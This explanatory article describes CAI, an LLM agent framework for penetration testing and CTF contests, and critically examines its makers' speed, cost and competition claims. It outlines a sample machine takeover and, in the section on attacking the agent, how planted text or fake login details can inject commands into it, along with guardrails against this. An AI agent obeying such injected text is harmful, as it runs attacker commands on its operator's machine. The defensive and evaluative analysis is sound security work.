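# CAI (Cybersecurity AI): Alias Robotics' open-source framework for AI hacking agents

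## What is CAI and how does it work?

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is a software framework that lets large language models carry out security testing. A user names a target and a goal in ordinary language. The model then picks a security tool, runs it, reads the output and picks again. CAI was released in 2025 by Alias Robotics, a company in Vitoria-Gasteiz, Spain, that specialises in protecting industrial and service robots from attack. The European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, gave €2,499,875 towards the company's €3,571,250 RIS project, named after its "Robot Immune System". Alias Robotics says this support sped up CAI's development.

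Alias Robotics intends CAI for penetration tests, bug bounties and capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty programme invites outsiders to report security flaws, usually for payment. A CTF is a hacking competition in which teams score by finding strings of text, called flags, that the organisers have hidden inside deliberately weak programs and machines.

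In this field, an agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory is called a scaffold (some writers say harness or framework). CAI is a scaffold, and the user chooses which model to connect to it. It works with more than 300 models, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and ones that run on the user's own computer. Any result reported for "CAI" therefore depends on both the scaffold and the model used.

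CAI grew out of PentestGPT, a research tool that Gelei Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023, and out of doctoral work at the University of Klagenfurt, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025). PentestGPT's model kept a tree of finished and outstanding tasks, proposed commands and condensed their output, while a person ran each command and checked the results. In their own history of the project, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues describe that person as the bottleneck. CAI executes the commands itself and feeds the output straight to the model. By January 2026, PentestGPT could also work without a human operator.

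### The six components

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, April 2025), the paper that introduced the framework, lists six components: agents, tools, handoffs, patterns, turns and a human in the loop. It leaves the details to the code and its README, the project's front-page documentation. Ecosyste.ms' *cai* entry reproduces the README as it stood in September 2025.

An agent in CAI has a model, a list of tools and standing instructions called the system prompt. It follows a scheme called ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), in which the model generates a reasoning step and then calls zero or more tools.

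Tools are functions that the model can call. The most important one runs Linux commands, which lets the model use existing security programs. Others search the web, execute code or connect to a remote machine. Developers can add any Python function as a tool, and one agent can serve as a tool for another.

A handoff is a tool that an agent calls to pass control to another agent. In the README's CTF example, one agent works on the challenge until it has a likely flag, then calls a transfer function that activates a second agent. The second agent only extracts the flag from the output.

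Patterns are arrangements of agents. The README defines a pattern as a tuple (A, H, D, C, E). A is the set of agents, H assigns a task from one agent to another, D picks the agent that acts in a given state of the system, C determines what messages agents exchange, and E maps each agent's inputs to its outputs. The common patterns are a swarm whose members pass tasks around freely, a planner with subordinates, a pipeline, an auction in which agents bid for work, and a single agent that keeps revising its own output. The April paper presents three ready-made agents: a red team agent for attack, a bug bounty hunter for web applications and a blue team agent for defence. They have similar tools but different objectives and methods.

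It is unclear how much these features add. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared models, they used the simplest setup CAI allows, a single agent with one prompt and one tool for running Linux commands. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved 19 of the 23 selected challenges.

CAI divides an agent's work into interactions and turns. An interaction is one reasoning step with its tool calls, and a turn is a series of interactions that ends when the agent finds nothing further to do or a human steps in. A person at the command line can press Ctrl+C at any moment, type guidance and let the agent continue with its history intact. Alias Robotics calls this human-in-the-loop control a cornerstone of the design, arguing that fully autonomous security systems "remain premature".

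### One task, start to finish

The April paper describes a run of CAI against Hackable II, one of the deliberately vulnerable practice machines distributed by the site VulnHub. The operator types one sentence asking for a penetration test of the machine's network address.

The agent first scans the machine and finds three services: file transfer, remote login and a web server. It then discovers that anyone can log in to the file transfer service without a password, and that files uploaded there can be opened through the web server. So it uploads a small script and opens it through the web server, which lets it run commands on the machine, though only with the limited rights of the web server's account.

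From there it searches the disk, follows a trail of planted clues to a scrambled password and recovers the original by testing it against a list of common passwords. The password opens an ordinary user's account, where the agent collects the first flag. The agent then checks that account's permissions and finds that the account can run one program with administrator rights. It uses the program to take full control of the machine and collects the final flag.

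None of these steps is novel, and the model may have seen a solution to this machine in training, since people post VulnHub solutions online. The loop still helped by returning each action's output to the model, because the next action depended on a detail in it. When PentestGPT was released, a person would have relayed those details by hand.

The model retains nothing between calls, so CAI sends it the accumulated history every time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that an average call has 13,953 input tokens (words or fragments of words) and 125 output tokens.

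### When a second model takes over

For its later competitions, the company paired CAI with alias1, its own security-tuned language model, and kept a more expensive model in reserve. The December 2025 paper gives a rule, based on two measures of uncertainty, for when to use the reserve model.

The first comes from perplexity. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Perplexity summarises how probable the tokens it actually produced were:

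P = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 1 means that every token was a certainty; a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a coin toss at every token. To get a score between 0 and 1, CAI divides the logarithm of the perplexity by the logarithm of the vocabulary size |V|:

H₁ = log P / log |V|

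The second measure starts from a number c between 0 and 1, the model's own estimate of its confidence in the overall solution. CAI turns it into an entropy:

H₂ = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

The uncertainty score is highest at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. A model that estimates its chance of success at 5% therefore gets the same low score as one that estimates it at 95%, although only the first needs help.

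A weighted harmonic mean combines the two scores, with typical weights α = 0.7 and β = 0.3:

E = ( α/H₁ + β/H₂ )⁻¹

The second measure usually has little effect on E, because the smaller number dominates a harmonic mean and H₁ will usually be much smaller. The paper plots a session with an average perplexity of 1.21, which gives an H₁ of about 0.017 if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Raising the stated confidence from 50% to 99% then lowers E only from 0.023 to 0.021.

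When E crosses a threshold τ, the reserve model takes over for k calls. Control then returns to alias1, and CAI recomputes the scores. Alias Robotics reports using k = 2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the reserve model, and claims this costs 98% less than using Opus alone.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the second model comes in when E is above or below τ. In the main text, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that it comes in when E exceeds τ. The caption to their plotted session says it comes in when E is below τ, and another sentence says this happens only when both uncertainty measures "remain low". The first version fits the mechanism's purpose and the plotted session, where a jump in perplexity at the eighth call raises E and triggers the second model. It also fits the mathematics, since a harmonic mean is high only when neither score is very small, which would give the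 cautious switching the authors say they want. Still, anyone rebuilding the mechanism from the paper would have to check the code to settle the point.

### Game theory in the prompt

In January 2026, CAI's makers added a layer of strategic advice called Generative Cut-the-Rope (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity AI*). A language model reads the session's log and draws an attack graph, whose nodes are things the agent has found (an address, a service, a weakness) and whose arrows are possible moves between them. In five real exercises, these graphs contained 70–90% of the nodes that human experts had marked. The software scores each move by how many messages and tokens, and how much money, separate it from the next weakness.

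It then treats the graph as a game. An attacker moves along a path towards a target while a defender, who cannot watch everything, inspects chosen nodes. The software computes the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the paper's worked example, the defender should put 67% of the effort into one node and 33% into another, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 3.5%. CAI summarizes these numbers in a short text and adds it to the agent's system prompt. The cycle repeats about every five interactions.

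The main test was 44 runs, each limited to 40 minutes, against a single practice target with Shellshock, a flaw public since 2014. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without guidance, 3 of 15 with a digest assembled by fixed rules, and 6 of 14 with a digest written by a language model. The abstract states that adding the digest raises success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but 20.0% is the rate with the rule-based digest; the rate without guidance was 13.3%.

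The samples are small, and Fisher's exact test on 2 of 15 against 6 of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The runs also don't isolate the effect of the game theory. Both digests used the same kind of equilibrium calculation, but the rule-written one produced only one more success than no guidance. The benefit, if real, may come mostly from having a language model stop and write advice. To separate the two effects, the test would have needed runs with model-written advice but without the equilibrium calculation, and it included none.

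The method was also tested in contests where teams attack each other's services and defend their own. In one game, an attacking and a defending agent that shared one graph won 52.4% of matches against an unguided pair, which won 28.6%. In a different game, they won 55% against a pair with separate graphs, which won 15%.

### CSI: CAI as one scaffold among several

By May 2026, Alias Robotics was selling a product called CSI (Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence) that includes CAI as a component. CSI lets users run several scaffolds with one command and routes their model calls through one local relay. The scaffolds include Anthropic's and OpenAI's general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex; Vibe, from the French company Mistral; and GCAI, a simplified relative of CAI. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran each scaffold on the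 same 33 challenges from Cybench, a public set of CTF problems, using the company's alias2-mini model for all of them.

| Scaffold | Challenges solved | Commands run | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 of 33 | 8,370 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 of 33 | 3,437 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 of 33 | 3,114 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 of 33 | 9,734 | $1,279 |
| CAI 1.0.4 | 7 of 33 | 386 | $727 |
| Four together, sharing findings | 19 of 33 | 17,666 | $5,480 |

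CAI came last, with less than half the score of two tools that were not built for hacking. Its settings may partly explain this. It ran with a small set of tools, a limit of 100 turns and a nominal cap of $10 per run, although its 33 runs cost $727, more than twice what that cap would allow. All the tools used the same model, so the gap is as direct a measure of the scaffold's contribution as CAI's makers have published.

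The best result, 19 challenges solved, came from running Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI in parallel with a shared folder, or "blackboard", for passing on findings. Without the folder, the same four running in parallel solved 17. Alias Robotics' commercial direction fits these results. In its announcement of version 1.0, *CAI v1.0*, the company says it does "not plan to compete with scaffolding providers" and offers support for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

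### What "open source" covers

Anyone can read CAI's code on GitHub, but the terms for using it are less clear. The April 2025 paper describes an "MIT license for research purposes", which is close to a contradiction because the standard MIT licence permits any use, including commercial use. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes code repositories, lists the licence as "other", and Alias Robotics' *Scaffolds* page calls it "MIT-compatible". The most explicit label is on pepy.tech, which tracks Python downloads and lists version 0.5.10 of the *cai-framework* package as "Dual-licensed MIT and Proprietary". According to the README, research use is free, but professional or commercial users must ask for a licence.

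In the README, Alias Robotics asks researchers to allow the collection of usage data "instead of payment". The data include usernames and IP information, and users can turn off some of the collection with a setting. The company also shares certain extensions only with partner firms.

On its *CAI* product page, Alias Robotics promises subscribers features six months or more before the open-source release, and its *CAI PRO* documentation lists alias1 as unavailable in the free edition. The setup behind the later competition results, alias1 with a reserve model, therefore requires a subscription, and a researcher with only the public code cannot reproduce it.

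### Attacking the agent

An agent like CAI can itself be attacked through prompt injection. Language models receive instructions and data in one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. A security agent reads web pages, files and error messages from machines that may belong to an adversary, and if someone plants text there that looks like an instruction, the model may act on it. In a chatbot, this might produce a bad answer, but CAI can run commands, and it runs many of them on the tester's own computer.

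Alias Robotics studied prompt injection against CAI itself in *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025) and built a layered defence. The README, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, describes guardrails that run alongside the agent and are on by default. Some check incoming text for known injection phrases, look-alike characters that disguise a word, and commands hidden by encoding, with a language model as a further check. Others block dangerous commands before the agent executes them, such as those that would send data out or open the machine to remote control.

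In December 2025, three months after that README, a critical flaw in CAI's tool for logging in to remote machines became public as CVE-2025-67511. Edoardo Ottavianelli had found it. The tool built a command line from several inputs but neutralised special characters in only some of them. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, an attacker can leave fake login details where the agent will find them. When the agent tries them, a command hidden in the details runs on the computer that hosts CAI. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67511* (2025) advisory rates the severity 9.6 out of 10, and GCVE's *Cybersecurity Ai* entry gives 9.7.

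The flaw affects every version up to 0.5.9. Alias Robotics released 0.5.10 on 19 December, nine days after the disclosure, and that version probably contains the fix. GCVE, GitLab and OSV all end the affected range at 0.5.9, and a database entry reproduced by GCVE (2025) labels one change to CAI's code as a "Patch". However, GCVE listed no fix at publication, GitLab still showed "no solution available yet" in May 2026, and OSV listed no fixed version in July.

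CAI itself has a serious security flaw. GitLab's January advisory, *CVE-2026-25130* (2026), describes several CAI tools that pass their input directly to the operating system's command line. One is a file search tool, which CAI runs without the operator's approval because it classifies file searches as safe. releasealert.dev rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 and lists all versions up to and including 0.5.10 as affected. Version 0.5.10 is also the newest that pepy.tech lists for public download.

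## How well did CAI do in hacking competitions?

Alias Robotics entered CAI in five live contests in 2025. All were Jeopardy-style CTFs, in which the organisers post separate, fixed challenges worth points and each team works through them at its own pace. CAI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the two March contests and mainly on alias1 in the three autumn ones. The table follows the December 2025 summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, except for the final rank in AI vs Humans, which comes from the organiser (CAI's makers list it as 21st).

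| Contest (2025) | Field | Best rank during the contest | Final rank | Flags | Hours active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans, March | 163 teams | 6th (hour 3) | 20th | 19 of 20 | 3 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March | 8,129 teams | 22nd (hour 3) | 859th | 30 of 77 | 3 |
| Dragos OT CTF, October | over 1,200 teams | 1st (hours 7–8) | 6th | 32 of 34 | 24 |
| Pointer Overflow, November | 635 teams | 14th | 21st | 58 | 24, over 60 clock hours |
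| Neurogrid, November | 155 AI teams | 1st (from hour 6) | 1st | 41 of 45 | 48 |

The makers' boldest claims are based on CAI's best rank at any point during each contest. They write that CAI peaked in the top 1% in four of the five contests, but their own table shows it did so in three. In the other two, its best ranks were 6th of 163 (top 4%) and 14th of 635 (top 3%).

### AI vs Humans

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, held this 48-hour contest with Hack The Box, a hacking-training site where CAI also spent a week climbing the public rankings. CAI solved 19 of the 20 challenges, finished first among the AI teams and won $750. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20. CAI came 20th overall, ahead of every other team that solved 19, because speed decided ties. It solved its last challenge 30 minutes before the next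 AI team did. It was also the first entrant, human or AI, to solve one of the challenges, four minutes ahead of a human team.

Results from the organiser, Palisade, make it seem less likely that CAI won because of its design. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Palisade also entered Claude Code, unmodified except for a prompt about CTFs. Like CAI, it solved 19 challenges, and it came 21st. CAI's makers had spent about 500 developer hours on their scaffold. Another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, also solved 19 challenges and came 33rd.

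Even CAI's speed advantage was modest. Anthropic also entered Claude, but the researcher in charge was moving apartments and started it 32 minutes late. Claude finished 30th with 19 flags. Anthropic calculates that with a punctual start it would have come 22nd and first among the AI teams. Those claims conflict, because CAI came 20th, but the late start clearly lost Claude several places.

The challenges were also fairly easy. CTFtime's *AI vs Human CTF Challenge* listing gives their difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium", and Palisade aimed for a level at which its earlier agent would solve about half. The challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Palisade picked ones that entrants could solve on their own computers, without attacking a remote machine, so the contest tested puzzle-solving more than breaking into systems.

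CAI's 20th place put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. CAI's makers put the number of competing teams at 163, and Anthropic puts it at 161. Petrov and Volkov list only seven AI agents, two of them Palisade's own. They had invited nine startups that build offensive AI, but none accepted. Alias Robotics volunteered.

### Cyber Apocalypse

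A week later CAI entered Hack The Box's large annual contest, which had 62 challenges and 77 flags in 11 categories. In three hours it completed 20 challenges, collected 30 flags and reached 22nd place. Its makers then switched it off. By the end of the contest, on 26 March, it had slipped to 859th of 8,129 registered teams, which put it in the top 11%. Among the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 22%.

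A rank after three hours mostly reflects speed on the easier challenges. Some teams may not have started yet, and an operator can run several copies of an agent at once while a human team is still dividing up the work. The rank doesn't show where CAI would have finished, because that depends on the harder challenges it had not yet solved. Anthropic let Claude keep running in a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies in June 2025. Claude was in 4th place after solving 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour. Over the next two days it solved two more and finished 39th.

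CAI captured 19 flags in AI vs Humans and 30 here, both within three hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also treat this increase as a sign of rapid improvement, but AI vs Humans had only 20 flags to find. CAI solved 19 challenges there and 20 here, and the two sets of challenges differed in difficulty and subject.

The other agents' results are better evidence for CAI. Palisade's Claude Code, which had almost matched CAI a week earlier, solved 5 of the 62 challenges and came 2,496th. Petrov and Volkov explain that their setup was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. CAI could do that, so its scaffold gave it an advantage here, at least over an agent that lacked a basic tool.

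### Dragos OT CTF

Dragos, an industrial security company, runs a contest on operational technology (OT), the computers that control factories, power grids and similar equipment. The 2025 contest lasted 48 hours, from 29 to 31 October. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes it almost hour by hour.

CAI started slowly, with 2,900 points after two hours, when the eventual winner, Gr1dGuardi4ns, had 7,300. It then solved challenges in several categories, took the lead at hour 7 with 11,700 points and had 13,300 an hour later. By hour 10 Gr1dGuardi4ns was back in the lead. CAI scored its last points at hour 20.3. Its makers paused it at hour 24 with 18,900 points, and it finished sixth.

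The claim that CAI was 37% faster than elite human teams comes from this contest. CAI's makers divided 10,000 points by the hours each team needed to reach that score, then compared CAI's speed with the average of the five teams that finished above it.

| Team (final rank) | Hours to 5,000 points | Hours to 10,000 | Hours to 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gr1dGuardi4ns (1st) | 1.68 | 7.47 | 9.28 |
| hxteam (2nd) | 4.43 | 20.37 | 29.52 |
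| OTóż.to (3rd) | 1.65 | 7.13 | 24.64 |
| Adamastor (4th) | 2.26 | 5.59 | 23.53 |
| TugaPwners (5th) | 2.11 | 5.84 | 24.27 |
| CAI (6th) | 3.45 | 5.42 | 8.57 |

CAI averaged 1,846 points an hour in reaching 10,000 points, 37% faster than the five-team average of 1,347. One team, hxteam, took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, which pulls the average down sharply. Without hxteam, the average is 1,561 and CAI's lead falls to 18%. CAI was 9.8 minutes, or about 3%, faster than Adamastor, the fastest human team. Yet hxteam finished second, so a team could do well without reaching 10,000 points early.

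The result depends just as much on the choice of milestone. CAI reached 5,000 points later than four of the five human teams, but it reached 15,000 before all of them, 43 minutes ahead of the eventual winner and about 15 hours or more ahead of the rest. This is more impressive than the result CAI's makers advertise, because after a slow start CAI got through most of the contest on the first day, and only one human team kept up. But the result does not support the claim by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in the December paper that CAI was "consistently" solving challenges 37% faster, since that figure comes from a single milestone in a single contest.

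CAI's makers had it open every available hint and accept the point deductions, but their published scores leave out the deductions. The hints also helped CAI's speed, which makes it harder to compare with the human teams' speed because nobody has reported how many hints they took. The deductions probably explain why Adamastor and TugaPwners, which had the same 18,900 points before penalties, placed above CAI.

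Alias Robotics partly attributes CAI's sixth place to the pause at hour 24. By then CAI had scored nothing for almost four hours and had two challenges left. No team solved the first, and only the top three teams solved the second, which was worth 1,000 points. CAI had already failed at the second with human help. It might have solved it with more time, but it had few points left to gain.

Sixth place among more than 1,000 teams is still CAI's best final result against humans. It predates a claim by Tenzai, a rival vendor, to have the first autonomous system in the top 1% of CTF competitors, which SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reported in March. It is unclear whether CAI counts as autonomous. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* case study describes a "fully automated mode", but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in the technical paper that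 people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave minimal hints. Relying on people sometimes slowed CAI down. In one 400-point challenge, it found the flag by searching a program file for the word "flag", but several minutes passed before a person submitted it.

### Pointer Overflow

The University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point's contest ran from 14 September to 16 November, and CAI joined on 4 November. It solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and 58 in total, earning 11,500 of a possible 16,000 points. It peaked at 14th place and finished 21st of 635. CAI worked for about 24 hours over a 60-hour period.

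That is a good result for two and a half days. The makers estimate that CAI would have reached the full 16,000 points after about 80 clock hours, which in effect assumes that it would keep up its average pace. But CAI was already slowing down, from 8,700 points in its first 30 hours to 2,800 in the next 30, or about 93 points an hour. To collect the remaining 4,500 in 20 hours, it would have needed to score 225 points an hour on the challenges it had so far failed to solve.

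The makers' comparisons with the leading human teams have a similar problem. The makers calculate that CAI solved challenges 17 times as fast as the top teams did on the teams' final day. By then, those teams already had 93–96% of the points and only their last few challenges left, while CAI could choose from the whole set. The makers also contrast CAI's 80 hours with the leaders' 31 to 54 days, but those are calendar days between a team's first and last solves, and nobody knows how many hours the teams spent playing.

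### Neurogrid

CAI won one competition outright, a 72-hour contest for AI agents that Hack The Box held in November 2025. It solved 15 challenges in the first hour, took the lead for good at hour 6 and finished with 41 of 45 flags. It scored 33,917 points, 1,925 (6%) more than the runner-up. CAI's makers report 43 hours of activity in their text and slightly more in their table.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim, based on Neurogrid, that CAI worked 20 times as fast as human teams, but the competitor they compared it with, 0ca, was running an AI agent. CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes. They write that 0ca needed more than 24 hours for the same score, which gives a ratio of a little over 20. A few pages later they refer to 0ca as "human teams", and their conclusion repeats the 20-fold advantage over humans.

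The rival agent also ran on a tight budget. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca describes starting with a free model on six machines, which solved eight challenges, then moving to stronger models from Google and Anthropic, and then to the coding tools Cursor, Claude Code and, on the last day, OpenAI's Codex. 0ca held back because of money, time and health, and regrets not using the best models from the start. The factor of 20 therefore mostly reflects how cautiously one rival began. 0ca still came fifth with 38 flags, three fewer than CAI.

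Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges (some with several flags) to human-only teams at the same time, so the AI teams' results can be compared with theirs. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32, according to Hack The Box's March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. 0ca lists three challenges that no AI team solved, two about exploiting memory errors in programs and one about blockchain.

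Below the very top, the AI teams did much better than the human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams completed 27% of the challenges on average and human teams 16%. On Hack The Box's broader measure, which includes every team that tried, AI teams had a 3.2-fold advantage overall and a 1.69-fold advantage among the top 5% of each group. In that top group, AI teams were about 4.1 times as fast as human teams. It is uncertain whether AI made less skilled teams faster. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams with a solve, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

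The AI and human teams were different kinds of groups. Entrants in the AI contest needed to have an agent ready, whereas 517 of the 958 human teams that tried a challenge solved none. The AI teams may also have had human help. Hack The Box describes them as having "human-in-the-loop oversight", and 0ca, who reports solving nothing by hand, encouraged the agents to try new approaches when they gave up and worked more interactively with Cursor on five challenges. The results therefore compare people supervising AI with people working without it.

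Accounts of the prize also differ. CAI's makers write that it won a "$50,000 top prize", while 0ca describes $50,000 in credits for AI services, shared by the top three teams. If 0ca is right, CAI won a share of the credits, but it is unclear how the teams divided them.

### Are Jeopardy-style contests "a solved game"?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude from these five results that Jeopardy-style CTFs have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". They argue that fixed challenges with known answers reward speed and computing power over insight, and that so many agents now score near the maximum that the contests no longer distinguish good agents from better ones. They want organisers to move to attack/defence contests, where teams face opponents who can respond.

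CAI's results don't show that hacking competitions are "solved", if that means an agent can expect to beat the best humans. CAI never finished first in a field that included human teams, and it never solved every challenge. Nineteen human teams solved every challenge at AI vs Humans, as did the best human team at Neurogrid. CAI's makers concede that around 5% of challenges resist automation, but CAI missed 9% of the flags at Neurogrid and 28% of the points at Pointer Overflow. Its five contests also didn't include the hardest ones. Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's CTF in April 2025, and Claude solved nothing in either.

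The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the scoreboard stops measuring human skill once agents can enter. This only requires agents to beat most people, which CAI and its rivals did throughout 2025. In 2026, players and organisers began describing this as a fact. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player from several top teams, argues that frontier AI "has broken the open CTF format". In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie writes that after a qualifier held by the team DiceGang, friends agreed almost unanimously that nobody could place well without some use of AI. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* says that only very hard challenges still distinguish players, which leaves beginners with no visible way to progress.

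CAI's makers were early and largely right about the contests, but their evidence was weaker than they claimed. Not all organisers have accepted their remedy. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of AI and gave those teams a separate scoreboard without prizes. LakeCTF, run by students at the Swiss university EPFL, banned language models because they are "too good at solving CTF challenges" (LakeCTF, *The no-LLM policy*). Its 2026 final, which brought ten teams to the campus (EPFL, 2026), kept the Jeopardy format.

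## Is CAI faster and cheaper than human hackers, and did it find real bugs?

The main figures for CAI's speed and cost come from its makers' own tests. In the April 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved CTF challenges 11 times as fast as humans and at 1/156 of the cost. They calculated both ratios from a benchmark of 54 challenges, 29 from Hack The Box and most of the rest from VulnHub and student contests such as CSAW and picoCTF.

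CAI got one attempt at each challenge and could call the model at most 100 times, with a person free to step in. The makers reported the combination of language model and agent pattern that did best on each challenge, so each result is the best of several first attempts. Someone facing a new challenge would not know which combination to pick. For the human times, the makers similarly used the fastest person on each challenge.

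The totals also seem to leave out failures. Three of the benchmark's four "hard" challenges account for the entire "hard" total, to the second, for both CAI and humans. The fourth, mental-poker, adds no time to either total, presumably because CAI didn't solve it.

| Category | CAI, total time | Fastest humans, total time | Human time ÷ CAI time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 7 minutes | 112.6 hours | 938 |
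| Reverse engineering | 9 minutes | 116.3 hours | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 minutes | 84 hours | 741 |
| Web | 9 minutes | 8.7 hours | 56 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 minutes | 10.7 hours | 23 |
| Breaking into programs and machines ("pwn") | 27.6 hours | 21.5 hours | 0.77 |
| Cryptography | 2.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.47 |
| All | 31.3 hours | 355 hours | 11 |

CAI's speed relative to humans varied erratically with difficulty. It was 799 times as fast on "very easy" challenges, 0.98 times as fast on "easy" ones, 11 times as fast on "medium" ones, 0.91 times as fast on "hard" ones and 0.65 times as fast on "insane" ones. This pattern is unlikely to result from difficulty alone and could be due to a few extreme values.

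### What the human clock measured

The extreme values are clearest in 18 small Hack The Box challenges, for which the makers published all the individual times. CAI needed under 42 minutes for all 18 and the humans almost ten days, making CAI 346 times as fast. Three "very easy" challenges account for 95% of the human time. On one of them, SpookyPass, CAI took 19 seconds and the fastest human took 116 hours. On the other two, CAI took about a minute each and the humans took 55 hours each.

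The 116 hours recorded for a very easy puzzle were not all spent working on it. For Hack The Box challenges, CAI's makers took the human time from the site's "first blood" record. First blood goes to the first person to solve a newly released machine or challenge, according to Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs*. *The Death of the CTF* (2026), a study of 423 Hack The Box machines, describes the recorded time as running from release to the first solve, so it includes any hours when nobody was trying. The two 55-hour times differ by exactly one minute, which suggests that one person reached both challenges in the same sitting.

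Some first bloods may not belong to a person. In *First blood by HTB-Bot*, a thread on the site's forum, a user explains that a bot often takes the award when several challenges are released together or when a challenge has already appeared in a contest. The timing can also favour humans. On another very easy challenge, the human record is 10 seconds, barely enough to open the files, so the winner probably already knew the answer.

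Without the three extreme challenges, the humans took 13 hours and CAI took 39 minutes, so the ratio of human time to CAI time falls from 346 to about 20. The median ratio across all 18 challenges is about 4.5, which is a better guide to a typical challenge.

The same three challenges are in the 54-challenge benchmark, where they make up 64% of the human time. Robotics makes up another 24%. The human total for robotics is exactly 84 hours, which looks more like an estimate than a measurement, and the makers don't label any challenge in their list as robotics. Without robotics and the three challenges, the overall ratio falls from 11 to 1.4.

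| Challenges included | Fastest humans | CAI | Human time ÷ CAI time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 355 hours | 31.3 hours | 11 |
| Without robotics and the three very easy challenges | 44.3 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.4 |
| Of these, 11 full machines | 16.2 hours | 27.1 hours | 0.6 |
| Of these, all other challenges | 28.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 7 |

The figure of 1.4 averages two very different results, since CAI was slower than the record on full machines and faster on small puzzles. Even the figure of 7 for puzzles is probably too high, because two more very easy challenges, with first bloods of about four and six hours, account for a third of the human time. Without them, the figure is 4.7, close to the median from Hack The Box.

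CAI's apparent weakness in cryptography is also doubtful. It was 1.6 times as fast as the humans on the six cryptography challenges from Hack The Box. It was slower at cryptography overall only because of challenges from outside Hack The Box, on which CAI's time was exactly two and a half hours and the human time exactly one hour. Those figures also look rounded.

### Full machines and the week on Hack The Box

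A Hack The Box machine is a whole computer to break into, usually in several stages. CAI solved 11 of them, but humans were faster on 10. The exception was BigBang, rated "hard", which CAI solved in 5 hours 56 minutes against a human record of 6 hours 16 minutes. Its worst result was on Cypher, a "medium" machine that took CAI two hours and the fastest human 17 minutes.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the machines the more realistic benchmark because people compete much harder on them. This competition also makes first-blood times a fairer measure, since strong players start as soon as a machine comes out. The recorded times have not always been reliable, though. A user in the forum thread *Official SneakyMailer Discussion* describes a glitch of about three hours. Several of the human times in CAI's comparison are under half an hour, so the glitch probably did not affect those.

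A tool that takes 1.7 times as long as first blood, the record for a machine, may still beat most players. CAI's times are closest to the record-holders' on the harder machines. It took 66 to 99 minutes on the five "easy" ones, whereas *The Death of the CTF* gives a median first blood of 29 minutes for easy machines released since November 2022. On the one "insane" machine, CAI took 4 hours 47 minutes, slightly less than the median of about 5 hours for that level. The record-holders may also have had help from AI, which *The Death of the CTF* describes as increasingly necessary for first bloods.

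CAI's makers argue that it could have attacked all 11 machines in parallel and finished within 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the best humans. But the 16 hours is the sum of the best human times on 11 separate machines, and Hack The Box releases only one new machine a week. If humans had also attacked the machines in parallel, they would have finished in 6 hours 16 minutes, their time on the slowest machine, BigBang, and CAI's lead would shrink to 20 minutes.

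CAI solved these machines and challenges during a seven-day run on Hack The Box with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reached the top 90 in Spain on day five, the top 50 on day six, and the top 30 in Spain and top 500 worldwide on day seven. Hack The Box awards points only for active content, and everyone loses a machine's points when it retires. A newcomer who solves a lot of current material in one week can thus overtake long-standing members who have been less active. The climb is good evidence that CAI can complete many varied tasks quickly, but it doesn't show that CAI is more skilled than the members it passed.

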